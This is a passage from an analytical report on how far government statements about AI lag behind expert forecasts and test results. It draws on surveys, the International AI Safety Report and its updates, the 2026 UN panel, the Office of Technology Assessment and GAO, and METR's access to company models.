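The National Academies have their own fast product, the rapid expert consultation. It addresses a narrow question that already has a body of evidence and makes no policy recommendations. The institution reviews it for errors before release, but it represents the views of its authors, not a committee consensus or the position of the Academies.

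That seems a reasonable trade-off for a question about what AI models can do this month, since another report can soon correct a mistake. It is riskier for a forecast. Questions about when general AI will arrive are rarely narrow questions with a body of evidence behind them, and a few authors working fast are likely to consult people they already know.

GO-Science also gave up some thoroughness for speed in 2023. It hurried the expert review and commissioned a smaller and quicker study of public opinion than it would have liked, and told readers so. Speed made sense with a summit weeks away. But the scenarios were not published for another 15 months, long enough for a fuller review, so the public got a rushed report whose evidence was more than a year old.

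### How soon medical reviews go out of date

Medical researchers have measured how old the evidence in their reviews is and how long the conclusions last. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question by searching databases up to a stated date, so the time from the last search to publication is easy to calculate. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* reports a median of 8.0 months for 300 reviews indexed between 2009 and 2011, with the slowest taking almost four years. The median time from the last search to a journal's acceptance was 5.1 months, so most of the delay came before acceptance.

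Kaveh Shojania and colleagues checked 100 reviews for signs that newer studies had made them out of date. They found such signs in 7 per cent on the day of publication and in 11 per cent within two years of the search, figures repeated in *Assessment of publication time in Campbell systematic reviews*. The median time before such signs appeared was five and a half years. In fields where researchers publish heavily, the median is just under three years, according to *Systematic online living evidence summaries*.

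An 8-month delay therefore takes up about an eighth of the time a typical medical review stays current, and nearly a quarter in a busy field. In that time, METR's time horizon grows between 2.4-fold and 6.7-fold, depending on which doubling time one uses. The comparison is loose, because a medical review goes out of date when its result changes, and many findings about AI still hold after several doublings, as GO-Science's five factors did. Still, a schedule that works for a review of blood-pressure drugs would be far too slow for a description of the best AI models.

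The medical studies also weaken the case for constant updating. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health research, had a policy of updating each review every two years but often missed that target. Of 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010, only 43 per cent had an update with a new search by June 2017, according to *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*. But of the 204 updates that included a combined analysis of the main outcome, only 8 changed the conclusion, and 111 had no new trials to add to that analysis. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes* reports that 3 to 9 per cent of updates change results and conclusions, and warns that frequent updates may waste resources.

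Updating can also take a lot of work. One team that repeated its search on animal models of nerve pain after three years had 11,000 new publications to screen. It makes more sense to watch for results that would change a conclusion and start a new edition when such a result appears. A foresight unit could do this for AI by deciding in advance which test result would make its slowest scenario untenable.

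### Evidence taken from other reports

The formula treats the evidence as new at the cut-off, but it is often older because official writers rely on surveys and on other reports that have their own cut-offs. For example, the survey that the White House's 2016 report on AI cited for the 2040 date had closed in May 2013, 41 months before the report was published.

Governments often get their science secondhand. In a 2021 article in *Science*, Yian Yin and colleagues traced the research that policy documents cited during the COVID-19 pandemic. Much of it was recent, so the delay can be short in an emergency. But most of the citations came from intergovernmental bodies such as the World Health Organization, and national governments got the science largely through them.

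Evidence about AI ages in the same way. GO-Science based its account of what AI could do in 2026 partly on the International AI Safety Report, which now has interim updates between its main editions. GO-Science then encourages policy teams to write more specific scenarios from its general ones, and the evidence gets older at each step.

Suppose a department picks up METR's 12-hour figure from the 2026 edition in December 2026, when it is ten months old. The department takes five months to draft and clear a strategy, and a local official reads the strategy a year after that. By then the evidence is 10 + 5 + 12 = 27 months old, in a document with 2027 on the cover. At METR's slowest doubling time, the horizon would have grown about 18-fold over those 27 months.

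Writers can spare readers this arithmetic by dating each figure, as GO-Science did when it gave the month of METR's measurement. Medical reviewers usually date their searches, but often only in the full text, where few people will look. Of the 300 reviews, 90 per cent gave the search date in the full text, but only 47 per cent gave it in the abstract.

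## How official statements on advanced AI changed from 2016 to 2026

Expert opinion on when general AI would arrive barely changed between 2016 and 2022. AI researchers on average gave even odds that machines would surpass people at everything by about 2060, so officials who wrote that general AI was "decades" away were in line with them. The researchers' date then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Official language also changed, in some cases before the surveys did.

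### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the main series of surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which was sent to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21 per cent) replied.

Grace's team asked respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defining it as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher bar than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where most jobs were enough, and higher than general AI, which need not be cheap. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the team fitted a smooth curve to them. The average of these curves put the probability of arrival at 10 per cent by 2025 and 50 per cent by 2061.

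| When researchers answered | Who answered | What they had to date | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | Machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Late 2019 | A separate sample of machine learning researchers | Machines doing every, or almost every, task people do now | 2060 |
| 2022 | Authors from the same two conferences | As in 2016 | 2060 |
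| October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. That group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier date, 2047. The team had invited authors from more venues than before, which might have changed the answer, but respondents from the original two conferences held much the same views as the rest. In the year before the survey, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and governments had begun to discuss regulating AI.

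The 13-year drop is smaller than the 17-year difference between two ways of asking the question. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead. In 2023 the first group put the 50 per cent chance at 2040 and the second put it at 2057, 34 years away. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the team averaged the two. The drop still looks real, because even 34 years is less than the 37 that the combined 2022 forecast implied.

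Changing "tasks" to "occupations" made a much larger difference. Grace's team asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which sounds like nearly the same question, and their date was 2116. An official could therefore have quoted either 2047 or 2116 from the same survey without misreporting it, and the choice would have mattered far more than reading the survey a few years late.

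The respondents also changed their forecasts for the distant goal much more than for nearer ones. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 questionnaires, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year.

Survey results also take time to be published. Grace's respondents had finished by the end of June 2016, more than three months before the White House report, but the results came out in May 2017. A straight line between the 2016 survey's two dates gives a 22 per cent chance by 2036, the end of the White House's twenty-year period. That is nearer to "very unlikely" than the 41 per cent from Müller and Bostrom, although officials could not have known it. The late-2019 results took two and a half years to appear and the 2023 results three months. Some of the lag in official statements may therefore come from delays in publishing surveys.

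### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Philip Tetlock, has tried to shorten that delay. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it recruited 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations to make monthly forecasts, mostly about outcomes that can be checked later. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18 per cent of US work hours and use 7 per cent of the country's electricity, about four and seven times the respective 2025 levels. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel also has about 60 superforecasters, people with highly accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

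The panel extends well beyond AI researchers. In the wave that ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counted 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Economists and think-tank staff therefore made up 57 per cent of the group, and their views differ from those of Grace's respondents for reasons unrelated to the passage of time.

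The institute also had to reword one of its results. It had described three ways AI might develop by 2030 and asked the panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best fit. The first version of its report presented the answer for the fastest scenario, 23 per cent, as the probability of that scenario. But a panellist may think rapid progress likely and still doubt that the others will recognise it, so an official who copied the sentence would have reported a probability that the panel had not given. The blogger titotal pointed out the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute changed the text while maintaining that its main findings stood. In the corrected version, which a commenter quotes under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert thinks 23 per cent of the panel will pick the rapid scenario.

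### American and British texts after 2016

Three months after the White House council recommended tracking milestones, a new administration took office, and the government does not seem to have published any milestone reports.

The council issued the first *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* in October 2016, alongside the report that claimed an expert consensus on "at least decades". The plan instead said that there was no general consensus, but that most AI researchers believed general AI was still decades away. The 2019 update kept most of the old text, including that sentence, and added boxes of new material. The sentence was still accurate almost three years on, since researchers who answered a survey later in 2019 gave even odds of general AI by 2060.

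The House of Lords committee on AI published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. The committee focused mainly on narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and said that general AI had seen little or no progress. It gave no date for the arrival of general AI, but its view matched the surveys, in which researchers thought general AI was a distant prospect.

British wording changed in September 2021, when the government wrote in its *National AI Strategy* that it took seriously the long-term risk of general AI whose aims do not match people's. Survey results can't explain the change, because the researchers' date was still about 2060. However, officials did not need a nearer date to start worrying. Grace's respondents in 2016 had already given a median chance of 5 per cent that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction.

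The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, delivered its final report in March 2021. The report's best-known date, 2025, was the commission's target for making the armed forces and intelligence agencies "AI-ready", not a forecast.

The White House updated the research plan again in May 2023, this time naming existential risk from general AI among the long-term dangers. The update came out five months before Grace's team sent out the questionnaire that produced the 2047 date. Officials and researchers were probably reacting to the same events, above all the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

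### Wide ranges instead of dates

The government leaders who met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 commissioned an international assessment of AI from a group chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, said that experts disagreed about the pace of progress even over the coming months and years, with some expecting it to be slow, some rapid and some extremely rapid. It gave no year for the arrival of general AI.

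This is the sentence all eleven members of the invented committee could have signed, but without the numbers. It could not become outdated, because nearly any outcome would fit it. This also made the lag between official statements and expert opinion hard to measure. When the estimate from Grace's respondents moved from 2060 to 2047, both dates fell within the range.

Later official bodies have also described a range of possible outcomes. In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*. It described four scenarios the OECD considered plausible, from progress that stalls to progress that speeds up until AI matches or surpasses people in most abilities. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the same month, Bengio's group likewise thought that progress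 by 2030 could level off, continue at its current rate or accelerate sharply.

The White House had said general AI was "at least decades" away, but by 2026 an intergovernmental body was treating something close to it as possible within four years. The new wording is more honest about the disagreement but less useful for choosing between policies, because neither group said how likely it thought each outcome was. Grace's respondents had given probabilities that could have filled this gap, including a 10 per cent chance by 2027.

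### Why the International AI Safety Report needed updates

Bengio's group stopped adding evidence to its first report on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced results from o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors at difficult mathematics and programming. Bengio added a note about it before the report's publication in January, less than two months after the cutoff.

Models like o3 changed how AI improved for the rest of 2025. Developers had mostly improved AI by training larger models on more data. Now they taught models to work through problems in many steps by rewarding correct answers, and gave them more computing power when they answered. The gains came quickly because developers did not have to build a larger model each time.

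The group behind the International AI Safety Report published two short supplements, called Key Updates, on 15 October and 25 November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). Bengio opened the first by saying that AI was moving too fast for a yearly publication to keep up, and that important changes could happen within months or even weeks.

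In the first update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, reported these changes in test results:

- On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 very hard questions from more than 100 subjects, models from early 2024 answered under 5 per cent correctly. By August 2025 the best answered about 26 per cent.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best models solved almost none at the start of 2024, about 40 per cent late that year and over 60 per cent by mid-2025.
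- METR's time horizon for software tasks rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year.

Bengio and the two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, gave different figures in an article published the same day, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025). The time horizon in the article starts at 40 minutes because they counted from January 2025 instead of a year earlier. Both sets of figures are correct, with growth of about threefold from January 2025 and nearly sevenfold from the earlier date.

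Other bodies have since continued some of these series, which shows how quickly the October figures aged in turn.

| Test | Around the start of 2025 | October 2025 article or update | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 5% | About 26% | 45% |
| FrontierMath, problems that take experts hours or days | About 10% | About 25% | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | About 75% | 85% | About 95% |

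The starting figures are uncertain. The UN panel gave 8 per cent for Humanity's Last Exam at roughly the same date and 19 per cent for FrontierMath in January 2025, about twice the figure in the article. The later rise is so large that the uncertainty hardly matters.

Bengio's group also warned that the scores could overstate what models can do. Models had memorised some of the SWE-bench problems from their training data, and in one study scores fell by as much as 65 per cent when researchers reworded the questions. Models succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time in simulated customer service. AI's effect on employment and wages across the economy was still small.

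The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards. The number of companies with a published framework for managing the risks of their most advanced models had more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. Models whose weights anyone can download were less than a year behind the best closed models, and the gap had narrowed. Developers had made their models better at resisting hidden malicious instructions, but a skilled attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

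How much did the updates help a reader? The formula for evidence age gives an answer for the subject of the first one, AI's abilities. With nothing between January 2025 and February 2026, the average reader's evidence would have been about six months older than on the day of publication. The October update split those twelve months into stretches of eight and a half and three and a half:

(8.5² ÷ 2 + 3.5² ÷ 2) ÷ 12 ≈ 3.5 months.

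One short paper cut the average age of the evidence on abilities by about two and a half months. Publishing it in July, halfway between the two reports, would have cut the average by three months, but the paper would then have missed some of the summer's results, including the first gold-medal scores by AI models at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The second update did not lower the average because it covered a different subject.

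### The UN panel's four months

The UN's AI panel worked faster still. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, and they first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, according to the United Nations Q&A page on the panel. They published their text on 1 July. Ressa said at the launch that they had written it in "about a month and a half" and that its figures ran through May (United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*).

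Because of this speed, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) could include events from that spring. It has a page on Mythos, an Anthropic model that found software flaws no one had noticed for decades. After Mozilla began using such models on its Firefox browser, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The report's evidence stops at the end of May and the next annual report is due in May 2027, so the evidence will be about six months old for the average reader. The equivalent figure for the British scenarios of AI in 2030 was 25 months.

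The panel held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, but left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication. The text shows small signs of haste, such as a statistic that compares today's jobs with those of 1945 in the summary and with those of 1940 in the body. In its press release, the United Nations (2026) presents the text as initial work ahead of a first comprehensive report in 2027.

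The panel worked quickly, but its members still had to reach agreement. Ressa said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and she described the findings as "the minimum we all agree on". The printed disclaimer describes a looser form of agreement, in which no member is expected to endorse every point. On either account, an early date for general AI was unlikely to survive. The panel described possible short-term, medium-term and long-term trajectories without putting years on any of them. It did quote forecasts elsewhere, including the median from a large survey of economists and other forecasters, who expected AI to add about 1.2 per cent a year to US productivity growth by 2030.

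The panel wrote that AI development was "outpacing prior expert assessments". This is a new kind of official statement, because it concedes that expert forecasts had been too slow. The panel's example, taken from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, was the Olympiad result, which it said came significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. Bengio led both the panel and the report, and at least two other panel members had advised on the report. A minister who found the same judgement in both documents would therefore have had only one opinion, like readers who saw Genex's biotechnology forecasts under the names of two official bodies.

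The panel was also a little behind METR, one of its main sources. The panel's doubling time of four to seven months implies growth of three to eight times in a year, while the 89-day estimate METR had published earlier in 2026 implies about seventeen times. The panel may have preferred the older estimate because it covered a longer period, but readers could not tell that a faster one existed.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

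Experts' forecasts of when general AI will arrive can't be tested until it does, but mathematics offers an earlier test. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, without help from AI.

In 2023, Grace's team asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Respondents gave it a 50% chance by 2050. That was 27 years away, the longest estimate for any of the 39 tasks on the list. They expected AI to produce theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal in 22 years.

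In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert said 60 per cent by 2040 and, according to Bazir's summary for a news site, 20 per cent by 2030. A straight line between the two figures reaches 50 per cent in mid-2037. The shift from 2050 to 2037 is only a rough sign that opinion had moved, because the two groups were different and "substantially assist" is easier to satisfy than "solve".

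On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. It showed that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute does not affect the forecast. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, for a fluid with no outside force, and they also relied heavily on AI, according to Terence Tao's post on the result that month. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another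 of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, also appeared in November.

The first proof came a week short of a year after the institute's questionnaire closed. With the Brier score, the panel's median forecasts do badly for the nearer date and fairly well for the later one:

- By 2030: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.
- By 2040: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

Someone who had said 50 per cent both times would have scored 0.25 on each. Those scores understate the surprise because they don't reflect how long before the deadline the event happened. A 20 per cent chance spread evenly over the years to the end of 2030 is about 4 per cent a year, and the proof arrived in the first year. One early result would prove little, but the Olympiad medals had already come earlier than many experts predicted, and a second Millennium problem followed within three months.

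Some experts may well have given a much higher chance than the median, and so been right. Bazir reports that disagreement among the experts accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in the forecasts.

The 2023 respondents were 24 years out on mathematics, but that doesn't justify bringing the date for general AI forward by 24 years, because mathematics suits current AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so developers can reward a model for correct work millions of times without a person reading any of it. Bengio and the lead writers noted in October 2025 that the most striking gains came where answers were easy to verify. Computers can't check plumbing, hospital management or most office work in the same way.

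### What the proofs overtook

OpenAI published its proof ten weeks after the UN panel's report. The panel had listed executing complex or multi-step projects among AI's remaining limitations. That may still be true of a construction project or a court case, but it is no longer true of mathematical research. The panel had measured progress in mathematics with the Olympiad and with FrontierMath, where the best score was 88 per cent. A reader could not have told from either that AI was about to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

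The panel's forecast is the part that has most clearly become outdated. The panel expected larger models and early agents in the short term, and "orchestrated networks of AI agents" in the medium term. Ten thousand agents working on one problem is such a network. The panel attached no years to these terms, so nobody can say exactly how far off it was, but few readers would have expected the medium term to arrive by September.

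Most of the report still holds. The proofs did not affect what the panel wrote about unequal access to AI, weak safeguards or the concentration of computing power in two countries. Its warning that policymakers may have to act before the evidence is clear looks more justified than it did in July.

### Lag or error, case by case

If consulting the experts directly on the day a statement came out would have closed most of its gap with later events, the problem was official lag. If the official would still have been nearly as wrong, the problem was expert error. For general AI, judgments of expert error are provisional because the outcome is not yet known, and the best available substitute is how far the experts have since revised their own forecast of when it will arrive.

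| Official statement | Distance from expert opinion at the time | What happened to expert opinion | Larger fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, October 2016 | Small on the date, large on the claimed agreement | Even odds moved from 2061 to 2047 by 2023 | Expert error, provisionally |
| House of Lords, 2018 | Small | The same | Expert error, provisionally |
| US research plan, 2019 | Small, although the wording was from 2016 | Even odds moved from 2060 to 2047 by 2023 | Expert error, provisionally |
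| UK strategy, 2021, and US research plan, 2023 | Officials changed their tone before the surveys moved | The surveys followed in late 2023 | No lag |
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | Up to date when published, well behind by the summer | Test scores rose quickly within months | Official lag, until the October update |
| UN panel, July 2026 | A month for most figures | A Millennium problem fell in 2026; the experts had put even odds in 2037 or 2050 | Expert error |

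The White House sentence summarized the survey it cited poorly, but respondents to Grace's survey gave an even later date that same summer. A fully informed official would have written something like "probably not for several decades, though perhaps one in five by 2036". That sentence would have been better, but it would still have relied on a date that experts later brought forward by 14 years.

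The 2019 plan is the strangest case. The council reprinted an old sentence, which is how official statements usually fall behind expert opinion, but the sentence was still current because researchers' views had not changed. Reprinting it in 2024 would have been a serious error. The council's procedure had no way to tell the two situations apart, and only a repeated survey of researchers could have done so.

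The verdicts on general AI could change, because the revised forecasts have not been tested and the researchers may have overreacted to ChatGPT. If general AI arrives in 2061, the 2016 respondents will have been right and the 2023 respondents wrong by 14 years. The verdict on the *International AI Safety Report* is firmer, because it concerned what AI could do at a given moment, which anyone could check, and the report changed its schedule because of the delay. A similar schedule change would not have corrected the mathematics forecast. Even an update published on 7 September 2026 that quoted every available survey would have said, one day before OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, that AI was probably more than ten years from solving one.

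## Whether staff, money and access make assessments faster

Official assessments may lag for four reasons. Governments may employ too few people who understand the technology, politicians may not ask for the reports, companies may keep the important evidence to themselves, or officials may expect more trouble from a wrong early warning than from a late one. A government needs to know which of these reasons applies before it pays for a remedy. Hiring analysts does not give them access to a company's evidence, and that access is little use if no minister wants the results.

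The best argument that a shortage of staff slows assessments comes from analysts. People whom Sylak-Glassman and colleagues interviewed at US agencies said they had more information than they could take in and that technologies changed too fast to follow.

Lack of demand could hold back even a well-staffed office. In 2016 the White House council recommended regular monitoring of AI milestones. Twenty departments and agencies had people on the subcommittee that would have done the work, but the next administration seems to have published no reports on the milestones.

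Secrecy matters more as research moves into companies. An official can read every published paper and still be behind if companies keep the best results internal. The White House council warned in 2016 that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and harder to monitor. Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knew about the technology and its risks came from AI companies, which the Trump administration had encouraged to police themselves.

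Critics can trace a false alarm to its author and date, but they have nobody in particular to blame for a late warning. Newspapers attacked NASA by name when the Arctic ozone hole expected in 1992 did not appear.

### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

For two decades the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment with its own budget and experts. Members had asked for it because they felt "outmanned and outgunned" by the executive branch, as Representative Chuck Mosher put it in 1972. According to the office's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the idea grew out of disputes over supersonic airliners and missile defence, and out of tension between Congress and the administration over a growing science budget.

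According to the Congressional Research Service, the office's first budget, for 1974, was $2 million, and it reported 42 staff. By 1995 its budget was $21.3 million, about four times as much after inflation. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 from 1985, and contractors brought the total to about 200. FYI's *On the Edge* (1995), a science policy bulletin, put the office's output at around 50 publications a year, roughly one for every four people working there.

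A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the office, and its chair alternated between the two houses. Staff could begin an assessment only if a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board asked for one. Federal agencies had to supply information on request, and the board could subpoena witnesses and documents.

Extra money did not make the office fast. Early critics complained that it produced too many short analyses, and later critics that it concentrated on long-range studies and neglected what committees needed. Its budget rose throughout, so a lack of money can't explain the change. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many reports arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University blamed the delays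 on thorough studies and rigorous peer review. The office's defenders pointed out that it also testified, briefed members and wrote memoranda, so committees did not always have to wait for full reports.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber explained the caution of the Office of Technology Assessment in his 1996 book *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*. Experts who work for one master, as a president's advisers do, come under pressure to take his side. The office worked for many committees and both parties, any of which could hurt it, so Bimber argued that it stayed neutral to survive. It set out options and left Congress to choose. This probably slowed its work, because every study had to withstand attack from both parties. It may also have left the office with many admirers but no faction willing to defend it.

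In January 1995 Republicans took control of both houses, having promised to shrink government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded the Office of Technology Assessment, admitted that it had done a good job but said other agencies could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye disagreed, saying that GAO (then the General Accounting Office) employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the Congressional Research Service was busy answering members' questions. Representative Henry Hyde backed a compromise that would have cut 50 of the office's 190 jobs, reduced its budget to $15 million and moved what remained into the Congressional Research Service, but Congress did not adopt it. Closing the office saved $22 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). By the Foundation for American Innovation's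 figures, GAO's 2019 budget was about 16 times the old office's, allowing for inflation.

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment. It could bring the office back, with its subpoena power, by funding it and appointing a board. The House tried in 2019 with $6 million, but the final budget left out the money.

### More analysts at the Government Accountability Office

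In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 for GAO to do one technology assessment as a trial. GAO published its report, on using biometrics such as fingerprints at the border, in November 2002. From then until 2019 it completed 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. In 2019 GAO set up a separate science team and planned to increase it from 49 analysts to 140.

GAO's output then rose sharply, with dozens of its two-page Spotlights as well as full assessments. Before 2019, an official who wanted GAO's view of a new technology would usually have found that it had not written one, and faster procedures would not have helped without analysts free to write the report. More analysts let GAO cover more subjects, but its speed on each one came from the short format.

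Funding depends on disputes that have little to do with technology. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half, from about $812 million to $415 million, while GAO was investigating whether the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld funds. Congress ultimately kept the budget roughly level. A science team inside a large audit agency has more protection than a small independent office, but opposition to the agency's other work can also threaten the team's funding.

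### Parliaments and foresight centres abroad

European parliaments organise assessments in different ways. The German Bundestag has paid an outside research institute since 1990, and an all-party group of members helps to choose the subjects. In France, 18 deputies and 18 senators sit on the parliamentary office and write the reports themselves, as Senator Laffitte did on information networks in 1997. Like the American office, some European ones have lost their public funding or closed. Denmark withdrew the public grant of its Board of Technology, which was well known for asking panels of ordinary citizens about new technologies, and the board became a private foundation in 2012. The Flemish parliament closed its own institute at about the same time.

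Finland has tried to guarantee demand for assessments by requiring politicians to discuss the long-term future regularly. Its parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Once in every parliamentary term, the government presents a report on the long-term future, and the committee of 17 members of parliament drafts the reply. The committee has also commissioned a list of 100 radical technologies and, about five years later, a revised one.

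Singapore put its Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2009, close to the prime minister. The centre grew out of scenario planning that the defence ministry began in the 1980s. It mainly serves senior civil servants who plan budgets and policies, so it does not have to win the attention of a divided legislature.

In 2021 GO-Science published a comparison of several countries with a reputation for foresight, including Finland and Singapore. It had commissioned the work from the School of International Futures, a non-profit that trains governments in foresight. The researchers read documents and talked to practitioners, then listed the features of an effective system, among them steady support from senior leaders, trained people and regular links to policymaking. A 2022 OECD study of Finland, based on interviews and workshops with officials, found that the country's foresight work was plentiful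 and good but did not influence government decisions much.

The OECD's finding counts against simple explanations based on either staffing or demand. Finland has the staff and a parliament that must take an interest, yet ministries can still leave the results unread.

Neither study measured speed or accuracy. Because the countries were chosen for their good reputation, nobody checked whether badly regarded systems had the same features. A better study would compare the dated claims in each office's reports with expert surveys from the same month and see whether bigger or better-connected offices trailed the experts by less. Japan's reviews of its old Delphi topics come closest, but the judges did not check the forecast dates, and the reviews cover only one country.

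### What government testers can see

Britain founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023 partly so that the government would depend less on what companies chose to publish. The institute tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before release if possible. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting good people to government for less than companies pay. But the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and they think the arrangement is under threat.

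If every company refused the AI Security Institute access before release and on release, the institute could still measure hacking ability in open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without permission. It found that recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Its measurements would therefore be roughly four to seven months behind the best public models, and further behind models that companies had not released. This estimate covers only hacking and assumes that companies go on publishing strong open models.

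The US counterpart belongs to the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well companies' advanced models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The administration did not release the text, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders cannot tell what the tests cover or what would count as failing. In July the government's standards institute had introduced a separate platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data should help with the problem of models memorising published test questions.

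The centre's independence is also in doubt. A White House office recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Bimber's argument about experts with a single master applies here, because a centre that reports to the White House has a reason to reach the conclusions the White House hopes for.

Even generous access to finished models only lets testers establish what those models do today. To judge how soon a much better one will arrive, officials would also need to know about models still in training, how much computing power the company is using, and whether its progress is speeding up.

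### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Companies gave METR, the non-profit behind the time horizon measure, several kinds of access during 2026.

| Assessment | What METR saw | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March | Their most capable internal models, including the raw written reasoning | Nearly everything that mattered to the conclusions |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, all from Anthropic, and ten working days of direct use | A summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it |
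| Anthropic's research, August to October | Internal data on models, training and computing power, and about fifteen interviews | The main conclusions, without most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the four-company exercise, and METR (2026) describes the September evaluation. Most official evaluators would welcome the September arrangement, but a questionnaire completed by the company is only as reliable as the company's answers.

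METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI had begun to speed up AI development. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to a blog summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and called that judgement very uncertain.

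Suppose an official in October 2026 had assumed that progress was continuing at the old rate.

- Progress the official expected over the past year: 1 year's worth at the old rate.
- Progress METR estimated: 1.9 years' worth.
- Shortfall: 0.9 years' worth, or about 11 months.

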